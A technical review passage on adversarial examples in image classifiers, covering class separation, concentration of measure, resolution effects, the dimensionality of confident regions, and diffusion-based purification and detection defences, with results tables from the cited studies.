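Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image collections for the closest pairs with different labels. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes. All distances in the table use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Data | Closest test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual attack limit |
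|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. SVHN had one image that appeared twice with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class withstands every perturbation smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, where that distance is 0.212, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on such data, and that current training methods cause the apparent trade-off.

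However, the theorem applies to whole classes, and the measurement covers only samples from them. In high-dimensional space, samples are almost always far apart, even when their classes overlap. If 10,000 images of random static were randomly assigned to ten classes, the closest pair from different classes would be about 0.9 apart, four times the CIFAR-10 figure, although the classes overlap completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new images, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

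Straight-line (ℓ2) distances between classes leave less room for perturbations. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest ℓ2 distance of 3.61 between classes in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Half of that distance is 1.80, slightly more than the ℓ2 length of 1.74 that results from changing every pixel value by 8/255. For German traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.90.

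*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that, even when classes are well separated, an image can lie nearer to examples of another class than to any example of its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gets it wrong without any attack. The robustness of trained networks also depends on more than the distance between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes and found robust accuracies from 91.3%, for digits with smoothed outlines, to 98.6%.

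Another approach calculates the fewest errors that any classifier must make under attack. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can move both to the same point, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. Yang and colleagues note that for typical attack sizes, this minimum is zero on standard datasets. The result follows from the distances in the table and shares their weakness of covering only the images in the sample. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents faster ways to calculate such minimums for many classes, with tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

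### Error sets that lie far from most images

If concentration of measure applied to real images, no classifier with a noticeable error rate could be robust, because nearly every image would lie close to an image it misclassifies. Researchers can test whether it does by searching for a counterexample, a set that contains 5% of the images but lies close to few of the others. A classifier that was wrong only on this set would have an error rate of 5%, and attacks would raise it only slightly.

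Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such sets. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the dense clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. In one search on CIFAR-10, the error set contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% lay within 8/255 of it.

They also compared their sets with adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.7%, which rose to 53.0% under attack, while an artificial error set containing 14.2% of the images grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, with steps of 0.3, the network's error rate under attack was 10.7% and the best set reached 8.3%, so the network was already close to the best result the search found.

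Boxes were a poor choice of shape. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat surface. For example, suppose a classifier is wrong about the darkest 5% of photographs. A step of 8/255 changes an image's average brightness by at most 0.031, so an attacker can cause further errors only on photographs slightly brighter than the cut-off. Prescott and colleagues searched for the best cut among directions derived from the principal components.

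The best set found for CIFAR-10 grew from 5.2% to 6.3% of the test images with steps of 8/255, and to 7.3% with steps twice as large. For MNIST with steps of 0.3, the best set grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. In a test on a Gaussian cluster, for which the exact answer is known, the method found a set that grew from half of the points to 84.18%, close to the theoretical minimum of 84.13%.

A search of this kind can only overestimate how strongly the images concentrate, since a better set may exist. These results are therefore strong evidence that concentration of measure does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be fragile. They do not provide a robust classifier, because building one from such a set would require knowing the correct label of every image outside it, even under attack.

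Real classifiers also make different errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that a realistic error set should contain many ambiguous images. They used a collection in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and scored an image's ambiguity as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

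If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog in a picture labelled "cat", the score is 0.6. The average score was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

When Zhang and Evans required error sets to have an average ambiguity score of at least 0.17, the best robust accuracy they found for a classifier with 8% errors was about 82%. Without this requirement it was 90%, and the best network at the time reached 66%. They interpret 82% as a limit on achievable robust accuracy. The true limit may be higher, because their search used collections of small cubes. The earlier search with boxes, which had no ambiguity requirement, also found a best value of about 82%, but a later search with half-spaces found almost 94%.

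### Image resolution and attack size

All these searches used small images. To test higher resolutions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on their three collections at 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. They used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text. Each design had four versions: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them and one that removed noise from them. Across the three collections and four resolutions, this made 192 networks.

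The researchers attacked each network by following the gradient in small steps until the prediction changed. They recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network for each collection and resolution. Each ℓ2 length is √(n × error).

| Data | Error at 64×64 | Error at 400×400 | Reduction | ℓ2 length at 64×64 | ℓ2 length at 400×400 |
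|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The attacks became much harder to see. On Food-30, the typical change to a colour value fell from 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels out of 255, and on ResynthDB it fell from 2.1 to 0.4. But the total distance the attacker had to move the image grew in all three cases.

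The number of values rises 39-fold between the two resolutions. If attacks stayed equally visible, their mean squared error would not change and their length would grow 6.25-fold, as it does for the best possible classifier when one enlarges images by copying pixels. If their length stayed the same, the error would fall 39-fold. The measured lengths grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.6, so these networks fall between the two cases.

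Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, offer a reason to expect the ℓ2 length of an adversarial step to stay constant as the number of input values, n, grows. In the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, the weights keep the same typical size, so a fixed change to each value moves a weighted sum in proportion to n. The usual random initial weights shrink as 1/√n, so the same change moves the sum only in proportion to √n. The change per value that an attacker needs therefore falls as 1/√n, which keeps the ℓ2 length of the step constant.

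Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds for many standard network designs before training. In their experiments, the growth in vulnerability persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training but faded with stronger regularisation. They also found that the gradients differed markedly between training and test images. They suggested that away from the training images, networks may tend to return to the gradients they had before training. They attributed the vulnerability to the networks and argued that higher resolution should, if anything, make images easier to classify.

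Some undefended networks did worse than this account predicts. On ResynthDB, the error needed to fool ResNet-50 fell 132-fold, from 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.26 × 10⁻⁸, so the ℓ2 length nearly halved, from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a task depends on weak cues. This is plausible for image generators, whose traces may lie in fine texture that shrinking a picture removes.

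It also means that the experiment does not isolate the number of dimensions. A 400×400 picture shows the same dish in more detail than a 64×64 picture, and the networks were generally more accurate at higher resolution. Experiments that add pixels without adding detail have had mixed results. Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary networks became easier to fool on enlarged digits. However, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* reports that enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 made attacks on a linear classifier no harder to see.

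The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224×224 before processing it, so they receive the same number of values at every resolution. Yet on Food-30, the error needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier still fell 6.5-fold as resolution increased, from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷. The network's input dimension cannot explain this drop, but finer detail in the pictures or the attacker's control over more original pixels might.

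Classifiers for this data don't have to become more fragile at higher resolution either. As with the photographs of dogs and churches, a classifier could first shrink each picture to 64×64 by averaging pixels, and an attacker would then need at least as large a mean squared error as at that size. The classifier would lose some accuracy, but attacks on Food-30 would need more than five times the mean squared error that fooled the best 400×400 network.

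### Attacks towards a chosen class

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that if the peak density of each class stays bounded, the extra step length for a targeted attack does not grow with the dimension. The mean squared error of a targeted attack therefore approaches that of an ordinary attack as images get larger. Their measurements of λ contradict the assumption of bounded density, so they tested the prediction on the most robust networks.

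The table shows how many times as much mean squared error a targeted attack needed to reach a 90% success rate. The hardest target is the class that required the largest perturbations.

| Data | Target | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
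| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

At every resolution, an attacker could choose which wrong class the classifier would output without needing a much larger perturbation. A ratio of 4 in mean squared error means a step only twice as long, and the attack could reach every target class from every original class. The ratio fell for VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem predicts. For ResynthDB it fell at first and then rose, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations.

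The lengths fit the theorem less well. On Food-30, the average targeted attack was 1.7 longer than the ordinary attack at 64×64 and 3.2 longer at 400×400. If each of the 30 classes filled an equal share of the cube, the cube inequality would give an extra length of about 0.7 at either resolution. The ratio also falls when the extra length grows more slowly than the ordinary attack, so the falling ratio is weak evidence for the theorem's mechanism.

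## Measurements of the region where a network is confident

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images, each a single point in the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to a class. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million points from each such region and compared their spread with that of real images. They concluded that a class's region has hundreds of times as many dimensions as its real images, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. Their data show that in ordinary networks these regions pass close to almost any input, but the dimension figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how one collects the points.

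### Collecting points from a confident region

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues repeated this procedure many times:

1. Start from an image of random static, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image a small step along the gradient of ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the class.
3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
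4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

The procedure sometimes stalled, mostly on robust networks. When it did, the researchers added momentum or random noise, or switched to another optimiser. The procedure never succeeded for two combinations of network and class. The researchers left out networks whose defences obscure the gradient, since sampling them would have taken far more computation.

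### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of points spreads over different directions. One finds the principal components, as for the boxes around image classes, and the variance λ_j along each. The ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102 ≈ 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

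The second estimate uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, a fraction μ^(−d) of points have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first, so fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives d. The median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. Facco and colleagues introduced this method in 2017, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, and recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsamples, since an estimate that stays level as the sample size changes indicates a well-defined dimension. For the networks' confident regions, the estimates were still rising at a million points, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

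The table compares points from the confident regions with real images of the same classes. "PR" is the participation ratio and "2NN" is the nearest-neighbour estimate.

| Network | Ambient dimension | PR, confident region | PR, real images | 2NN, confident region | 2NN, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
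| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32×32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, room and building scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The ImageNet measurements use a lower confidence threshold of 0.8.

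Confidence has to be defined differently for CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as confidently matched if the cosine was at least 0.6. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 with a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. The sampled region therefore excludes typical photographs of what the prompt describes.

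As a control, they also used the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had almost the same dimension as the real prompts' regions, and samples from all the regions looked like static. So the estimated dimension in CLIP depends little on what the text means.

### What a high estimate means

Strictly speaking, every confident region has the full 3,072 dimensions. The network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an image's predicted class has a probability of 0.95, a small enough change to the image in any direction keeps that probability above 0.9. This is true of both robust and fragile networks, and of people, who still see a cat after someone adds faint noise to every pixel. The real images in the table represent the data region, which is much smaller than the set of all pictures a person would confidently call a cat.

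The estimates therefore describe how a sample spreads, and a wide spread does not imply a large volume. The corners of the cube, which are the images in which every value is 0 or 1, are isolated points with no volume, yet a random selection of them varies equally in every direction and so has a participation ratio of 3,072. Conversely, if we add noise to the real images of a class until the noise has as much total variance as the images, the set gains thickness in all 3,072 directions, but its participation ratio rises only from 10 to about 40.

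Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the two dimensions "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Inferring a gap in volume from a gap in dimension requires a measurement of volume, which they estimated only by treating the region as an ellipsoid.

### The influence of the starting noise

Random static varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change to the static is enough to make a standard network confident, the resulting samples are still mostly static, and their spread comes from the static.

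One can check this by working out what pure static would score. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio depends on the number of samples. A software package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives an approximate correction. When every pixel is known, it reduces to

1/measured ≈ 1/samples + 1/true.

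A million images of static in 3,072 dimensions would therefore score about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard CIFAR-10 network. In 150,528 dimensions they would score about 130,800, within a few per cent of the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP.

The nearest-neighbour estimates also agree with what static would give. The squared distances from one image of static to a million others closely follow a bell curve, which determines the typical gap between the smallest and the second smallest. From this gap, the estimate for static would be roughly 480 in 3,072 dimensions and 3,500 in 150,528. The reported values are at least 500 and at least 3,450.

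Salvatore and colleagues' own analysis of the samples supports the same conclusion. For standard networks, the variances along the principal components cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of static, which is 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The samples also contain about equal amounts of coarse and fine detail, as white noise does, whereas coarse patterns dominate real images.

A different starting set would give a different result for the same network, even though the confident region would be the same. For example, an image of one uniform colour is fixed by three numbers. Without added randomness, gradient ascent always takes the same start to the same end, so samples produced from uniform-colour images would form a set of at most three dimensions.

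So for standard networks and full-size CLIP, the dimension estimates show little except that the samples stayed close to where they started. That closeness is important because it means a small change to almost any image of static is enough to make the network highly confident in any chosen class.

For the most robust networks, the samples moved much further and their participation ratio fell to about 250, so the network clearly shaped them. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that the samples' main directions of variation overlapped with those of real images only slightly more than expected by chance.

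### The ellipsoid formula

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a confident region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional cube. They estimate the average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid as

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 along each axis. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the full difference remains there and gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre. These directions add nothing if the ellipsoid reaches that far, and otherwise add the square of the remaining gap.

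In their example the radii range evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions then has an average squared distance of 3,052/6 ≈ 509, nearly as much as the 512 between two random points. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, but Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. The formula's value is lower because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and the ellipsoid's short radii leave more points outside than the sphere would. A direct calculation with the uneven radii gives about 51.

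The region's size matters as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 5 has an average squared distance of (22.6 − 5)² ≈ 311, compared with 11 for a ball with a radius of 19.3. Even a squared distance of 50 means a step of length 7.1, about four times the length of a full 8/255 attack (1.74). A flat surface without edges must have at least 3,054 of the 3,072 dimensions for the distance to fall to 1.74.

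A region's volume is a more reliable guide to its distance from random images than its dimension is. By the cube inequality, a region that fills one billionth of the cube lies within a distance of about 2.4 of at least half of all random images, whatever its shape. But random images look like static, and neither result gives the distance from photographs to the region.

### Eighteen networks compared

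If high dimension causes fragility, the confident regions of more robust networks should have lower dimension and lie further from a typical input. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. As robust accuracy rose, both dimension estimates fell. The average squared distance from static to the confident region was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest.

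The participation ratio varied a great deal between classes. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, it was 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and a person could recognise the animals in the samples. Most samples from the other networks and classes were unrecognisable.

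The researchers made several checks:

- Participation ratios for the CIFAR-10 networks levelled off before the sample reached a million images. The nearest-neighbour estimates did not, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same at every sample size.
- Starting from photographs instead of static gave slightly shorter distances to the confident region for trucks, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks.
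- ImageNet networks with at least 70% accuracy on unaltered images showed the same trends over nine classes.

These checks make the correlation credible, but other causes could produce it, such as the slope of the network's output. A gentle slope lengthens the path from static to 90% confidence and widens the margin around photographs. The starting noise can be reshaped more along a longer path, which can lower the participation ratio. Training that flattens the slope could therefore improve robustness and reduce the measured dimension without either causing the other.

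The fixed threshold is another problem. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust ImageNet networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to images they classify correctly, so even the lowered threshold of 0.8 excludes many real photographs. Halving all of a network's logits would turn a two-class confidence of 95% into 81%. The confident region would shrink, but the network's predictions and robust accuracy would not change. Setting each network's threshold by its confidence on real images would remove much of this effect.

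The distances are also a poor estimate of how far away a robust network's nearest error is. A squared distance of 600 is a length of 24.5, but the network with 71.07% robust accuracy gets the other 29% of test images wrong after changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, which have a total length of at most 1.74. The sampled distances are larger because the sampling procedure has to reach 90% confidence in one particular class and does not look for the shortest route, while an attacker only needs to cross the nearest boundary.

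Salvatore and colleagues hypothesise that robustness is impossible until the dimension of these regions falls to that of human concepts. This is not true of all classifiers, because the first classifier in the plane has confident regions with more dimensions than its data, yet has no adversarial examples. Only an experiment that changes the dimension directly could show whether it is true of networks trained on photographs.

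### Random slices through input space

The earlier study *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) started from a training image of a different class instead of static. It laid a random flat slice of d dimensions through the image and used gradient steps within the slice to look for a point where the target class had a high probability. Two flat surfaces in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if slices of d* dimensions are just large enough to reach a probability of 50%, the region has an effective dimension of D − d*.

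For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension of every class was above 3,000. Noise in the starting images cannot explain this result, so it is better evidence that confident regions are extensive than the participation ratio is.

The method still measures size and distance rather than dimension in the strict sense. Suppose the region is a solid ball of radius r in D-dimensional space, with its centre a distance L from the starting image. A random d-dimensional slice through that image typically passes the centre at a distance of L√(1 − d/D), and it hits the ball if this distance is less than r. The effective dimension is therefore D·r²/L². When r is half of L and D is 3,072, the effective dimension is 768, although the ball has all 3,072 dimensions.

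Fort and colleagues found the opposite relationship between dimension and robustness. Among ordinary networks of different widths, those with higher-dimensional confident regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets also raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

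The two studies can both be right, because they measured different quantities on different networks and random corruption is a much weaker test than a chosen step. But together their results are evidence against treating dimension as a simple measure of fragility. A network gets better at recognising cats when its cat region grows to include more noisy photographs of cats and worse when it grows to include photographs of dogs, and the region's dimension doesn't show which has happened.

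Fort and colleagues also listed a participation ratio of about 260 for the real images of a CIFAR-10 class, which would be about the same as the ratio for the most robust networks. But 260 cannot be the ratio defined above, because they found that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to 98/0.9² ≈ 121. The later figure of about 10 is consistent with that limit.

### Confident regions near real images

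In the simple picture, a step takes an image out of its cluster. These measurements also show that the space outside the cluster contains the confident regions of particular classes, and that in standard networks all of these regions come close to the same inputs. The confident region for cats, for example, extends to within a short step of an image of a dog, so the dog image can become a confident "cat" without reaching the cluster of cats.

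The test with photographs is also relevant to the dimpled manifold. If a decision boundary came close only to the sheet of real images, reaching another class should take a much shorter step from a photograph than from static. Salvatore and colleagues found that the step from a photograph was only slightly shorter. This suggests that the networks are sensitive across much of the cube, although the ascent could hide some of the difference if it overshoots the boundary.

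Samples that look like static do not show whether robust networks place the boundary between two recognisable classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched for inputs to an image generator that produced pictures two networks classified differently, each with high probability, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. Using the generator kept the pictures much closer to natural images than gradient ascent from static does. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 pictures, with ten judgments per picture.

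Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the judgments about pictures made with that network. The design guarantees an average near 50%, because whenever two networks disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's answer. The even split still means that no network was clearly closer to people than the others. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the split was not due to meaningless pictures.

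Reznik and colleagues also ran a test without this built-in average, showing the same pictures to 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making them. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The disagreement therefore extends beyond the networks that the search exploited, and it occurs on pictures that people classify fairly consistently.

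## Defences as tests of the geometric explanation

If adversarial examples fool a classifier because they lie outside the data region, a defender should be able to stop them by moving each input back into the region before classifying it, a method called purification, or by detecting and rejecting inputs outside the region. Both defences need a model of where the data lies. If either defence fails, the explanation may be wrong, or the model of the data region may be too poor to test it.

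### Early purifiers

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator, a network that turns short random vectors into images resembling the training data. For each input, the defence searches for the vector whose image is closest to the input and gives the classifier that image instead. The generator's images form a low-dimensional surface, so the defence directly attempts to project inputs onto the data manifold. In the original tests on MNIST, accuracy under attack stayed above 90%.

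*PixelDefend* (Song and colleagues, 2018) relies on density instead. It uses a network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones and so assigns a probability density to every image. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples mostly had lower densities than real images. PixelDefend changes each pixel slightly to raise the image's density. On CIFAR-10, this increased accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%.

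Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that much of this protection came from hiding the gradient that attackers follow. An attack that accounted for the purifier cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. For Defense-GAN, they found adversarial examples close to the original digits and on the surface of images the generator can produce. A perfect projection would leave these examples unchanged, so the idealised defence has an accuracy of 0%. The real defence kept 55% because its imprecise search does not return them exactly.

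A generator's surface also contains images that resemble no real digit, so an adversarial example on that surface may still lie outside the true data region. Finding such examples therefore does not refute the geometric explanation.

### Diffusion purifiers

Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a much better model of images. It mixes the input x with random noise z,

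√a·x + √(1 − a)·z,

and a diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. In a common setting for CIFAR-10, a is about 0.9. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the denoising should produce a natural image. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes both this method and compression that produces realistic images as ways of projecting inputs onto the manifold of natural images.

DiffPure is hard to test because every purification uses new random noise, and because the exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes so much memory that many researchers approximated it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients and found DiffPure less robust than Nie and colleagues had reported. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the same random noise that the purifier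 would use in the test. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, did not give the attacker the noise but purified each attacked image ten times.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure and a close variant, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. The classifiers and attacks differ somewhat between rows.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' original test | 70.64% |
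| Two re-tests with stronger attacks | 46.84% and 45.83% |
| Majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Attacker knows the random noise | 23.7% |
| All ten purifications must give the right class | 17.19% |

The second row roughly applies to an attacker who has only one attempt and can't predict the noise, and the last row applies to one who can resubmit an image. The test with known noise is the most informative about geometry, because it removes the protection of unpredictability. The usual way to attack a randomised defence is to average the attack over many noise draws, but this lowered the accuracy of Yuezhang and Wei's purifier only from 71.9% to 59.3%. The averaged attack had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the best attack for a particular draw.

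Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. They limited these with a measure of perceived similarity rather than a cap on the change to any one pixel value. Even with majority voting, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.13% for every purifier and classifier they tested.

Some researchers argue that attacks on a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model mainly exploit the purifier. Their theorem describes the diffusion model's weights as changing with the input, but the weights are fixed and only the image's path through the model changes. Still, the purifier is a neural network, and attackers can find inputs that it turns into images of the wrong class. If this is the main reason the defence fails, the fault lies in its model of the data region.

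### How purification changes an image

Purification does not usually restore the original image. In one of Yuezhang and Wei's tests on CIFAR-10, attacked images were an average distance of 1.08 from the clean originals, and purified images were 3.64 away. As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more than the attacked ones did, but the purifiers whose outputs most resembled clean images were not consistently the most robust.

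Most of the extra distance came from the random noise. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrank differences between inputs. Images about 1.00 from the centre of a small neighbourhood ended up about 0.24 from the centre of the purified images. Robust accuracy was higher when the shrinking was stronger. It was 0.1% when steps kept 55% of their length, 8.6% when they kept 30%, and 35.3% when they kept 20%.

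A shortened perturbation can cross the boundary only if the classifier's margin is even shorter. Yuezhang and Wei used the classifier's margins and the amount of shrinking to predict robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for three purifiers, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

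A Gaussian cluster shows which steps shrink most. Suppose a purifier moves each input towards higher density in small updates of size h. Each update multiplies a displacement by

1 − h/v,

where v is the variance of the data in that direction. If v is 1 off the data and 100 along it, and h is 0.5, then after five updates only 3% of an off-manifold displacement remains, compared with 97.5% of an on-manifold one. Yuezhang and Wei found the same pattern in diffusion models.

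Removing off-manifold displacement therefore protects a classifier, as the explanation predicts. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks confined to their approximate CIFAR-10 manifold needed an average length of 1.87, while a limit of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. If a purifier removed all displacement off that manifold, a similar network should classify a large share of attacked images correctly. By this rough estimate, the 23.7% in the table is due more to an imperfect purifier than to a false explanation.

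Even a perfect purifier of this kind would not be enough for ImageNet, because on-manifold attacks needed perturbations with an average length of only 0.85, and the usual limit of 4/255 allows lengths up to 6.1.

### Purifiers from 2026

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) gradually adjusts an input towards a target built from several denoised copies. Copies made with a lot of noise supply the coarse structure, and those made with little noise supply the detail. The best variant reached a robust accuracy of 88.57% on CIFAR-10 in the main test, which used approximate gradients. In a stricter test on 128 images, which followed the whole purification process, the simplest variant fell from 88.27% to 71.09%, but a variant with a learned model of typical attack perturbations kept 87.50%. A separate test with smooth perturbations reduced standard diffusion purifiers to 0% and left the variant with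 the learned model at 90.10%.

These results are much better than DiffPure's, but with only 128 images, chance alone could shift the 87.50% by about six points either way. The attacks also averaged over random noise, a method that missed most of the vulnerability in Yuezhang and Wei's tests. Testing against an attacker who knows the noise would show how much of the protection comes from moving images towards the data. The best variant also uses information about what attacks look like, and the geometric explanation does not imply that a defence should need it.

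*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages shown to AI agents. Robustness depended on the overall noise level, and estimating from each input where or how strongly to purify did not improve it further. Transformations that need little computation did badly once the attacker knew about them. On 60 pages, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

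### Detecting inputs that have left the data

A detector only has to recognise that an input has left the data region, without moving it back. Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated the intrinsic dimension around each input from the distances to its nearest neighbours. Suppose the data surface has 20 dimensions and an input on it has its nearest neighbour at distance 1 and its tenth-nearest at 1.12. If the input moves a distance of 2 straight off the surface, these distances become about 2.24 and 2.29. The estimate rises from 20 to about 91 because the two distances are now almost equal.

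Ma and colleagues made this measurement in a network's hidden layers. They found consistently higher values for adversarial examples and built an effective detector, according to *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025). But Athalye and colleagues evaded it with adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 5%. They had not designed these examples to evade the detector. The high estimates may therefore have reflected the attacks in the original test more than departure from the data in general.

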